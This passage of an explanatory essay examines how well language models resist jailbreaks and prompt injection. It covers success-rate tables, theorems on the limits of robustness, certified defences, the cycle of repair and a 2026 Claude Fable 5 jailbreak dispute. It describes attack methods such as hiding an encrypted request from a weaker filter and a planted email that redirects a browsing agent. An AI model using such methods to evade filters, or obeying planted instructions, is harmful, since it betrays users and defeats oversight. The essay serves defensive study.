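The comparison also leaves out how often each side pays. One training run protects every user, but an attacker may have to pay again for each forbidden request. If training costs \$10 million and raises the price of an attack from \$10 to \$1,000, most casual attackers will give up, even though the developer has spent far more than any of them. A universal jailbreak removes much of the developer's advantage, because one person can pay to find it and everyone else can copy it.

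### Results for recent models

Frontier developers have much larger training budgets than the academic groups whose defences Nasr and colleagues broke, and their models have clearly improved. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tests Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with four families of automated jailbreak, making hundreds of thousands of attempts across 7,826 harmful aims in ten categories. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judging models agreed.

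All three models resisted most of the attacks. Static methods of disguising a request had almost stopped working, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted over several tries. This would be expected if training had dealt with known disguises and left a smaller set of weaknesses that an attacker has to search for. But the study tested finished models and doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

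OpenAI's recent results are easier to connect with training. Much of its work on GPT-5.6 went into classifiers and other safeguards around the model. For GPT-6 Astra, it says it invested further in the model itself and used new training techniques for robustness. On OpenAI's own jailbreak tests for cybersecurity, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a large improvement for one generation.

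A refusal rate on a set of tests is not the chance of stopping a persistent attacker. If an attacker made ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 59%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the same calculation gives more than 99%. Real attempts are not independent, so neither figure is a forecast. OpenAI also states in the safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra that the model is more robust over longer sequences of actions. OpenAI based this on its own tests and on internal and external jailbreak testing.

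Anthropic does report separate prompt injection results for one attempt and for many. It publishes them in system cards, which describe how a developer tested a model before release. The table combines results that VentureBeat, Digital Applied (2026) and The Decoder took from these cards.

| Claude model | Kind of test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Using a computer through its screen, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
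| Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding in a restricted environment, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |

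In the February 2026 results for Opus 4.6, an attacker with one attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 79% of the time. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance, eight would have been enough to reach 79%, so the other 192 seem to have added very little. Some scenarios were probably easy to break and others close to impossible, so an attacker would have gained more by switching to a different scenario than by retrying the same one.

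Opus 4.6 also looks safer at coding than the later Opus 4.8, with a rate of 0% against 2.09%. The tests may well have differed, so this is poor evidence that the model got worse. Comparisons within one test are more reliable, and in the same test as Opus 4.8, Fable 5 had a rate of 0.41%, about four-fifths lower. If that is the share of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts succeeded, attackers hardly ever succeeded. If it is the share of single attempts that succeeded, an attacker making 200 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once.

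You also can't tell how adaptive a test was from the number of attempts. Fifteen attempts could be prepared attacks sent one after another, which is still a static attack set, or each could respond to the last failure, which is much closer to what Nasr and colleagues did. Opus 5's perfect record in the browser tests is likewise hard to compare with the other results without knowing how long the attackers searched and what they learned from each failure.

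Newer models do not always resist misuse better than older ones. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its other recent models, though it did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. Developers train for many things at once, and resistance to one kind of misuse can weaken while something else improves.

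A product's score also depends on the safeguards around the model, as the results for Opus 4.6 with and without them show. The same will apply to any scores for the two products in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), which share an underlying model but have different safeguards.

Large public competitions test models against people who can adapt freely. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) organised one for prompt injection, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Competitors had to hijack an AI agent without the user noticing. Dziemian (2026) reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. Each model faced about 21,000 attacks on average, so a model could have stopped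 99.99% of them and still have failed at least once.

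## Mathematical limits on robustness, and what they assume

The experiments on adversarial training don't show whether it failed because the developers used too little data or because no amount would have been enough. A theorem can settle this, but only for the simplified setting it covers. Some theorems prove that robustness takes more data than ordinary accuracy does. Others prove that no amount of data is enough, but most of these either apply only to a standard of perfect robustness or assume something about language models that may be false. These limits are separate from the limit on dual-use requests, which comes from missing information.

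### How many examples robustness takes

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a very simple classification problem. Every item belongs to one of two classes, $y = +1$ or $y = -1$, and consists of $d$ numbers:

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma z.$$

Here $\theta$ is the average item of the first class, $-\theta$ is the average item of the second, and $z$ is random noise. The entries of $\theta$ have a typical size of 1, while the noise scale $\sigma$ grows in proportion to $d^{1/4}$. When $d$ is large, the noise makes any single number a poor guide to the class, but all $d$ numbers together still identify it.

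One labelled example is enough for ordinary accuracy. The learner multiplies the example by its label to get weights, $w = yx$, and classifies a new item by the sign of $\sum_j w_j x_j$. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, with high probability, this rule is wrong at most 1% of the time, because it combines many weak clues.

An attacker who can move each number by up to $\varepsilon$ can lower the total by $\varepsilon \sum_j |w_j|$, as with the simple image classifier in the previous section. After one example, the weights are mostly noise, so this sum is large and the attack works. Averaging $n$ examples shrinks the noise in each weight to about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The attack fails once $\varepsilon\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ is small, so $n$ must be large compared with $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$, and therefore with $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$.

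The exact result has two halves. For changes of moderate size, averaging keeps the error under attack to at most 1% if

$$n \ge c_1\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}.$$

But every possible learning method has an average error under attack of at least $\frac{1}{2}(1 - \frac{1}{d})$, hardly better than a coin toss, if

$$n \le c_2\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}.$$

The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ do not depend on $d$ or $\varepsilon$. Ignoring the logarithm, a hundredfold increase in $d$ means ten times as many examples, and doubling the size of the attacker's changes means four times as many.

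To prove the second half, Schmidt and colleagues consider an ideal learner that has seen $n$ examples and formed an estimate $\bar{z}$ of $\theta$. Given those examples, new items of the two classes should scatter around $\bar{z}$ and $-\bar{z}$. With few examples, the estimate stays close to zero. If no entry of $\bar{z}$ is larger than $\varepsilon$, the attacker can subtract $\bar{z}$ from every item of the first class and add it to every item of the second. Both classes then scatter around zero, so the learner cannot separate them.

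This theorem is encouraging, since enough training examples do produce a robust classifier. Schmidt and colleagues also found signs of a data shortage in practice. A network trained by robust optimisation on small colour photographs classified altered versions of its training photographs almost perfectly, but got only 47% of new altered photographs right.

The extra examples may not need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the error under attack into two parts, one measuring accuracy and the other measuring whether the answer stays the same when the input changes. A developer can reduce the second part without knowing the right answer. However, a larger training set can widen the gap between robust and ordinary models, according to a proof cited in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020).

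A better design can sometimes replace the extra data. In a second problem that Schmidt and colleagues studied, every number is $+1$ or $-1$ before the attack. An attacker who moves each number by less than 1 cannot change its sign, so a classifier that first rounds each number back to $+1$ or $-1$ undoes the attack. One example is then enough again. This kind of rounding helped with handwritten digits, which are almost black and white, but made no significant difference with colour photographs. The equivalent for a language model would be a step that turned disguised requests back into their plain form, and nobody knows how to build one that works on every disguise.

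Model size also affects how many examples robustness requires. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) studies models that learn from examples in the prompt, and finds that the number of extra examples needed again grows with the square of the attack's size. In its artificial test problem, the multiplier on that square fell from about 1,195 to 675 as the model's capacity rose from 16 to 256, so a sixteenfold increase in capacity reduced the extra examples needed by a little under half.

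All these results assume that the attacker chooses from a known set of small changes. Developers have no agreed set of such changes for language, so they cannot use these formulas to work out how many jailbreaks to collect.

### A bad behaviour with a small weight

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a much more pessimistic result, which makes no mention of the amount of training data. They treat a language model as a mixture of two models, one badly behaved and one well behaved. If $P(s)$ is the probability that the model assigns to a text $s$, then

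$$P(s) = \alpha P_-(s) + (1-\alpha) P_+(s),$$

where $P_-$ is the bad component and $\alpha$ is its weight before the model has read anything. Safety training makes $\alpha$ small. According to the theorem, if $\alpha$ is above zero, some prompt will bring the bad behaviour out.

The proof uses Bayes' rule, like the earlier calculation about users who claim permission. After the model has read a prompt $s$, the odds that the bad component is producing the text are

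$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

An attacker can raise these odds with sentences that the bad component is much more likely to produce than the good one. Wolf and colleagues assume that each sentence drawn from the bad component raises the logarithm of the second ratio by more than a fixed amount $\beta$ on average. After $n$ such sentences, the odds have grown by a factor of about $e^{\beta n}$, which eventually outweighs any fixed $\alpha$.

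They score behaviour from $-1$ (very bad) to $+1$ (very good), and assume that the bad component scores at most $\gamma$ on average, where $\gamma$ is below zero, whatever comes before. Then some prompt brings the whole model's average score for its next sentence below $\gamma + \varepsilon$, and the number of sentences it needs is

$$n = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \ln 4\right).$$

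This $\varepsilon$ measures how close the model's score comes to the bad component's, and is unrelated to the $\varepsilon$ in Schmidt and colleagues' theorem.

Suppose safety training cuts $\alpha$ from one in a thousand to one in a million. The term $\ln(1/\alpha)$ only doubles, from 6.9 to 13.8. With $\beta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the prompt grows from about 11 sentences to about 18. To force the attacker to write 1,000 sentences, the developer would have to reduce $\alpha$ to about $10^{-433}$.

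Generating $m$ answers and showing only the best-behaved one has a similarly small effect in this framework, since the attacker needs just $\ln(m)/\beta$ more sentences. A system prompt helps more, because the length of the attack grows in proportion to the length of the prompt. Refusals during a conversation also help the developer, since they are text that the good component would write. That fits the experiment by Yang and colleagues in which invented refusals made models less compliant.

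Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B, using a copy trained to behave badly as a stand-in for the bad component. For a behaviour labelled "agreeableness", they estimated that the chat model would adopt the behaviour after about three sentences from this copy, and it did. They also estimated that $\beta$ was five times higher for the chat model than for the version without safety training. If so, safety training may make a bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out. If $\beta$ rose fivefold while $\alpha$ fell from one in a thousand to one in a million, the first part of the formula would fall from 6.9 sentences to 2.8. They present this as a conjecture, based on a few measurements of mild behaviours in an old model.

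### What the mixture leaves out

Unless the theorem's other assumptions also hold, a harmful answer can have a probability above zero without any prompt that makes it likely. For example, if a model ignores its prompt and writes a harmful sentence at random one time in a thousand, no prompt can make harmful sentences more likely.

The theorem does not apply to this model because the model has no component that always behaves badly. If it had one with a fixed weight $\alpha$ above zero, it would produce entirely harmful texts of any length with a probability of at least $\alpha$. But the model produces ten harmful sentences in a row with a probability of only $10^{-30}$, and this probability falls towards zero as the text gets longer.

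Chat models respond to their prompts, but perhaps not in the way the theorem requires. Once the evidence points to the bad component, the mixture cannot return to the good one. A real model could learn to treat a long run of harmful text as a sign of an attack and refuse. Qi and colleagues taught Llama 2 something like this with answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. In Wolf and colleagues' terms, such examples make the good component produce some harmful openings too, so a harmful opening is weaker evidence for the bad one. Training data can therefore reduce $\beta$ as well as $\alpha$, and if $\beta$ falls towards zero as the prompt gets longer, the formula no longer holds.

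There is a good reason to expect $\alpha$ to stay above zero if the bad component exists. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, point out that much safety training only changes the probabilities of answers the model could already give. In a typical case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that depends on its reward:

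$$P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto P_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda},$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\lambda$ controls how far the model may drift from its earlier behaviour. A very bad reward makes an answer extremely rare, but no finite reward brings its probability to zero. Dutt and colleagues also report that harmful answers never disappeared in tests with filters, but they identified harm by keywords, so this is weak evidence.

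*Mission Impossible* (2024) contains another theorem, headed "Jailbreak is unavoidable". It assumes that the attacker can find prompts that move the model's output a certain distance towards harmful answers, and then gives the probability that one of them will produce a harmful answer. This assumption reasonably describes a strong attacker, but it takes for granted the point in dispute, which is whether training can stop attackers from moving the output that far.

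### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Developers can put a filter in front of the model instead of relying on its training. The filter has to use less computing power than the model, or it would add too much cost and delay. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this difference in computing power can let harmful prompts through.

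Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which a person can make quickly but nobody can solve quickly. The maker multiplies two secret primes to get $N$, picks a number $r$, and asks for

$$r^{2^t} \bmod N.$$

The solver has to square repeatedly, starting from $r$ and doing it $t$ times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by $N$ each time. Cryptographers believe nobody can do this much faster without knowing the primes, even with many computers in parallel. The maker knows the primes and can take a shortcut. Real puzzles use enormous primes, but in a small example with $N = 7 \times 11 = 77$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$, the solver squares ten times and gets 16. The maker divides $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ by $(7-1)(11-1) = 60$, keeps the remainder 4, and calculates $2^4 = 16$.

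In the construction, the attacker encrypts a harmful request so that only someone who solves the puzzle can read it. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits. The attacker feeds them to a text-generating program in place of the random bits it uses to choose words, and the program writes an innocent-looking prompt. The target model recovers the bits from the words, solves the puzzle and carries out the hidden request. A filter that cannot run long enough to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one.

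Let $G$ be any source of innocent prompts with enough variety. Ball and colleagues proved that there exist a model $M'$ and an attacking program $G'$ such that every filter that runs much faster than $M'$ satisfies

$$\Pr[\text{filter blocks a prompt from } G'] \approx \Pr[\text{filter blocks a prompt from } G].$$

If the filter blocks 1% of innocent prompts, it will also block about 1% of the attacks. Training the filter on more examples does not help, because the theorem covers every filter that is fast enough, however its developer built it.

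The theorem proves only that such a model exists, whereas the headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) refers to AI protections in general. Ball and colleagues designed $M'$ to look for hidden puzzles and follow any instructions it finds. They concede that this behaviour may be contrived, but reply that weaknesses that look artificial have often mattered in cryptography. In 2016, for instance, a thief used a flaw that had seemed theoretical to steal more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network. In the conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), they add that an outside body, such as a regulator, would need a filter that works on every model, so one exception would defeat it.

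That reply is convincing for a filter that must work on any model, but less so for a company that filters its own. Real disguises also tend to be much cruder than the one in the proof, which makes prompts look exactly like innocent ones. A filter can block text it cannot read, though it will also block some innocent prompts.

Ball and colleagues' second theorem concerns filters that check answers. It covers even filters that run for longer than the model, but it assumes that the harm is very hard to detect, as it might be in a complicated business plan that subtly recommends turning away certain clients. Many jailbreaks produce answers whose harm is easy to recognise, and Ball and colleagues accept that an output filter is easy to build in such cases.

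Neither theorem rules out better training of the model itself. A model that can decode a hidden request can also judge it, as o1 did with the ROT13 message. Ball and colleagues conclude that a system's judgement has to be part of its intelligence, which is as much a reason to train models for safety as it is a reason not to rely on weak filters.

### Theorems that rule out perfection

Several theorems from 2026 establish that a perfect defence is impossible under certain conditions. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, consider a program $D$ that rewrites each prompt before the model reads it. Every prompt has a danger score $f(x)$, and a prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold $\tau$. They proved that $D$ cannot have all of these properties at once:

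- It is continuous, so that similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- It leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- It brings every prompt's score below $\tau$.

We can see why by picturing the prompts as points on a line, with the safe ones to the left of an edge. $D$ leaves every safe prompt unchanged, however close it is to the edge. Because $D$ is continuous, it must also leave the prompt at the edge unchanged, and that prompt scores exactly $\tau$ when a safe prompt must score below $\tau$. The failure is very slight, but Bhatt and colleagues also proved that if danger rises steeply enough beyond the edge, a whole region of prompts remains unsafe.

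A computer has checked the proof, so the only doubt is whether it applies to real defences. A filter that either blocks a prompt or lets it through is not continuous, because a tiny change to the prompt can flip the decision. Bhatt and colleagues list such filters among the defences their theorem does not cover, along with safety training and output checks. They also prove that, for a finite set of prompts, a program that rewrites prompts to make them all safe must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. A defence can be designed to do this, for example by replacing every dangerous prompt with the same harmless sentence.

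*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) does concern the model's own weights. It assumes that the network computes an analytic function, which is so smooth that its values in any small region determine its values everywhere connected to it. If the developer wants one formula to hold exactly for harmful inputs and a different formula to hold exactly for harmless ones, no set of weights can satisfy both. But an analytic function can come as close as one likes. For instance,

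$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-100x}}$$

is never exactly 0 or 1, but at $x = -0.1$ and $x = 0.1$ it is within 0.00005 of them. A developer would be delighted with a model that came that close to perfect refusal.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) examines programs that check a model's output. If the model can produce any finite text, a perfect checker exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always work out whether a text breaks it. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would eventually do something harmful is not, because no algorithm can predict what every program will do.

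The proof shows that a perfect checker would give an algorithm for deciding whether any text breaks the policy. The algorithm searches through all prompts and random choices until the model produces the text, then applies the checker. The search always ends because the model can produce every text.

For an undecidable policy, every checker gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many texts, but these can be a tiny share of all texts. If texts consist of zeros and ones and a checker makes one mistake at each length, it makes infinitely many mistakes but misjudges fewer than one in a million billion texts of length 50. Amer and colleagues state that they prove no minimum error rate. They also note that limiting the length of outputs makes a perfect checker possible in principle, since a finite list could hold every verdict, though for real models the list would be far too long to write down.

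These theorems rule out a guarantee that a defence will work on every input, but a developer does not need that guarantee if the remaining attacks do little damage.

### Attacks that exist but are hard to find

An attack that provably exists does no harm if nobody can find it. A password of 128 random bits has $2^{128}$ possible values, one of which opens the account. Trying them all at a trillion guesses a second would take about ten billion billion years, so security engineers accept such a system.

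Counting attacks can mislead. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) proves that if a system has one adversarial prompt, it has infinitely many. If the list of such prompts were finite, someone could add text that the model ignores to the longest one, making a longer adversarial prompt that was not on the list. But every prompt made this way contains the original attack, so a developer who fixed that attack might well stop them all.

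In theory, limited computing power can stop an attacker as well as a filter. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) presents a classification problem in which robustness is possible because the attacker's computing power is limited. This example is also artificial, since the paper modifies a natural problem to get the result, and it leaves open whether the same can be done for a task like image recognition.

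For language models, theory offers little guidance on how hard attacks are to find. Wolf and colleagues' proof draws its prompt from the bad component, which a real attacker cannot reach. They worked around this by training a bad copy of the model, which is easy with an open-weight model but harder with a closed one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, repeats the security researcher Nicholas Carlini's point that adversarial text is so hard to search for that it is unclear how anyone would check that a model had become robust. *Position* (2025), a critique of research in this field, adds that the best attacks now often come from human experts, so a failed automated search is weak evidence that the model is robust.

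A developer can still measure how much effort the known attacks take. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures the computing power an attacker needs to reach a 50% risk of a harmful answer. It tests the open-weight model Tulu 3 after successive stages of training. After the first stage, neither a gradient attack nor one driven by a language model reached 50% within its computing budget. Later stages made the model easier to attack. These figures are upper limits on the computing power required, because someone may find a more efficient attack.

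### Guarantees against restricted attacks

Developers can avoid this uncertainty by proving that a whole class of attacks will fail. They first have to define the class exactly, as researchers do for images. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) does this for attacks that add at most $k$ tokens to a harmful request. Its method, erase-and-check, runs an ordinary safety filter on the prompt and on every version with at most $k$ tokens erased. If the filter flags any of them, the system blocks the prompt.

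To prove this, suppose the filter flags the harmful request $R$, and an attacker adds at most $k$ tokens to make $R'$. One of the erased versions of $R'$ is then $R$, which the filter flags, so the attack fails no matter how much computing power the attacker uses to choose the extra tokens.

The number of versions the filter must check depends on where the attacker may put the added tokens. The table gives this number for a prompt of 100 tokens, if the attacker may have added up to 20.

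| Where the attacker may add tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 1,811 |
| Scattered throughout | About $7 \times 10^{20}$ |

The system also blocks more legitimate requests, because each extra check is another chance for a mistake. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts, and its mistakes were independent, 21 checks would block 19% of harmless prompts. The true figure should be lower because the versions of one prompt are very similar. Still, accuracy on safe prompts fell in the tests as the erased length grew.

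Other methods, such as SmoothLLM, rely on random changes. SmoothLLM alters random characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses, which should weaken attacks that depend on exact wording. Its original guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds, because the attack success rate falls gradually instead of dropping to zero. The paper replaces the assumption with a probability of failure estimated from real attacks. The resulting guarantee is more realistic, but it depends on future attacks resembling the measured ones, and an adaptive attacker will try to use attacks that don't.

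Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, delete random parts of the user's text instead, and combine the results over many samples. Suppose an attacker has changed 5 tokens out of 100. A random sample of 10 tokens misses all five with probability

$$\binom{95}{10} \Big/ \binom{100}{10} \approx 58\%.$$

If the model refuses whenever it is given only unchanged tokens, most samples will lead to a refusal. But the model has to recognise a harmful request from a tenth of its words. If it is given 20 tokens instead, the probability that a sample contains only unchanged tokens falls to 32%, so most samples include the attacker's tokens. Cheng and colleagues therefore trained the model to handle missing text. On Llama 3, their method cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%. It scored 94.1% for usefulness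 on harmless requests, compared with 74.3% for methods that alter characters.

These guarantees are useful against attacks that add a string of odd tokens to a request. They don't cover translating the request or turning it into a story, because either one changes nearly every token. Against those attacks, erase-and-check works no better than the filter it uses, so the developer again has to rely on what the filter or the model has learned from examples.

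## The cycle of discovery and repair, and whether it is an arms race

No existing guarantee covers an attack that completely rewords a request, so developers deal with many such attacks only after someone finds them. They study the attack, repair the model or its filters, and wait for the next one. People often call this an arms race, which suggests that both sides keep increasing their efforts and neither gains a lasting advantage. Whether the description fits depends on how many future attacks each repair stops, how quickly developers make the repair, and how much work the next attack takes.

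### One repair, step by step

A repair starts when the developer learns of an attack, perhaps from a user, an outside tester or its own search programs. Before releasing GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes what happened to the best one it found.

The developer first reproduces the attack to check that it works and to see how much damage it could do. OpenAI tried its jailbreak on CyberGym, a collection of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of steps. With the safeguards' blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's skill. With the safeguards on, the attacker could still solve 10.0%.

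The developer then needs more examples, because a model trained on one reported prompt may learn only its exact wording. Another language model writes variations that use the same trick with other requests and phrasings. The developer retrains the main model on these or uses them to update a classifier. Updating the classifier is usually quicker, because it is smaller and the change doesn't affect how the main model handles everything else. After OpenAI added further safeguards, the success rate of its jailbreak fell from 10.0% to 0%.

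Before releasing an updated classifier, the developer has to check for false positives, which can easily outnumber the attacks. Suppose 100 out of 10 million requests use the new jailbreak, and the updated classifier catches 99 of them but also blocks an extra 0.1% of harmless requests. It then blocks about 10,000 harmless requests to stop 99 attacks. That may be acceptable if the attacks help people build weapons, but not if they only produce swearing.

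The developer also has to check that old repairs still work, because later training can undo them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra mentions regression tests, which repeat the jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing.

After a repair, somebody finds another attack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, attacked GPT-5.6 in several rounds. It found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round, even though OpenAI improved the safeguards after each one. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

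### Repairing from a single example

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) make the best case for data as a repair tool. They tested how well a developer could block a whole type of jailbreak after seeing only a few examples, rather than trying to build a model that resists every attack. They had a language model write many variations on each example and compared five ways of using them. Fine-tuning a classifier that checks the user's input worked best.

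After seeing one example of each jailbreak strategy, this classifier cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on the kinds of jailbreaks it had seen and more than 15 on variants it had not. Suppose an attack originally works 48% of the time. A 240-fold cut lowers that to 0.2%, so an attacker who makes independent attempts needs about 350 of them for an even chance of success. A 15-fold cut lowers it to 3.2%, and the attacker needs only 21 or 22 attempts.

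Both reductions are impressive for so little data, and they show that a model can learn much more from an attack than its exact words. But the unseen attacks were variants of strategies the classifier had been trained on, so the result is little evidence of how well it would handle a strategy nobody has thought of yet. The number and quality of the generated variations also mattered, so a developer with a better model for writing them can probably make better repairs.

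A rapid response also requires the developer to notice the attack. An attacker who posts a jailbreak online gives the developer the one example it needs, but an attacker who uses it quietly may be able to keep using it for months.

### Attackers that developers train

Developers can find some attacks before outsiders do by training their own attackers. OpenAI described one that targets the agent in its Atlas web browser in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025). The attacker is a language model trained by reinforcement learning. It can send a draft injection to a simulator, which runs the browser agent and returns the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses these to revise the draft and tests it again before producing a final version.

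In OpenAI's example, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. An email planted in the inbox made the agent send the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on attacks of this kind and released it. The company's own attacker has an advantage because it can read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders cannot. Even so, OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering, and thought it unlikely that anyone would ever solve it completely. It aimed to make attacks harder and more expensive.

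By September 2026 OpenAI was using a more general attacker called GPT-Red, which learns by playing against the models it attacks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), training against GPT-Red helped raise the share of indirect prompt injections that failed from 96.23% to 99.79%. The share that succeeded fell by a factor of about 18.

GPT-Red also supplied the attacks for this measurement, so the model may have become good at resisting GPT-Red in particular. The jailbreak tests give better evidence that its resistance generalises. Half the prompts in the fixed set came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, and Astra refused a high share of the whole set. It also did better than earlier models against adaptive attackers that were quite different from those used in training. But all of these attackers were OpenAI's own, and outsiders may come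 up with attacks that these did not try.

Known attacks do get solved. The table shows how OpenAI's models scored on two fixed collections of prompt injections, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Injections through connected services | Injections through search and function calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.649 | 0.423 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.971 | 0.568 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.998 | 0.697 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.000 | Not reported |
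| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.000 | 0.910 |

OpenAI dropped both tests for Astra because recent models did too well on them for the scores to be informative, so developers do eventually beat a fixed set of attacks.

### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Most jailbreaks attract little attention, but in June 2026 a report of one contributed to US export controls, and Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks to comply.

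Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, after doubling the number of staff working on its safeguards over the previous month. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that a public bug bounty had produced about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, though two attacks worked on specific tasks. Anthropic also ran its own automated attacks, which could go back and try another route when blocked. In that test, which consisted mostly of simple tasks, the attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8.

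Shortly after the release, a well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's restrictions and posted screenshots of outputs on subjects including explosives and cybersecurity. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic said some of the outputs came from other models and the rest contained only general information from public sources. The company accepted that the method could get a model to continue after a refusal, but said the separate classifiers guarding against the worst uses still worked.

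Part of this dispute is about the word "jailbreak". Getting a model to continue after it refuses is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense. Anthropic reserves the term for attacks that also defeat the core safeguards and get meaningful help with something dangerous. This narrower definition is more useful for deciding which attacks to repair first, but it lets the company report fewer jailbreaks.

Amazon's researchers made the next finding when they used a series of prompts to get restricted information about cyberattacks. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the matter to senior officials on 11 June (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Unauthorised Chinese access and broader fears about cybersecurity were reportedly also reasons for the government's response.

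On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the national security concern.

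The concern is understandable. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, which Anthropic considered better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards separated the public version from the restricted one. An official who heard that researchers had bypassed the safeguards could not have known immediately whether the weakness was small.

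Anthropic replied that the technique had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It thought a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model offered to hundreds of millions of people, and that a standard requiring such recalls would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

According to Anthropic's fuller account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026), Fable 5 had also written code in one case to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit a flaw. When Anthropic tested other models on the same material, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

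If a much weaker model gives the same help, an attacker gains almost nothing by jailbreaking Fable 5 to get it, so these particular outputs could do little extra harm. That doesn't fully address the worry that the same trick might work on something more dangerous. Anthropic said that the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to its strongest model and reached only routine defensive work that the safeguards blocked as a precaution, though the company had an obvious interest in that conclusion.

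Anthropic repaired the weakness anyway by training a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It said the few responses that get through may lack the detail an attacker would need. It gave no figure for variants of the technique, which matters because Peng and colleagues found a large difference between familiar and unfamiliar variants. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

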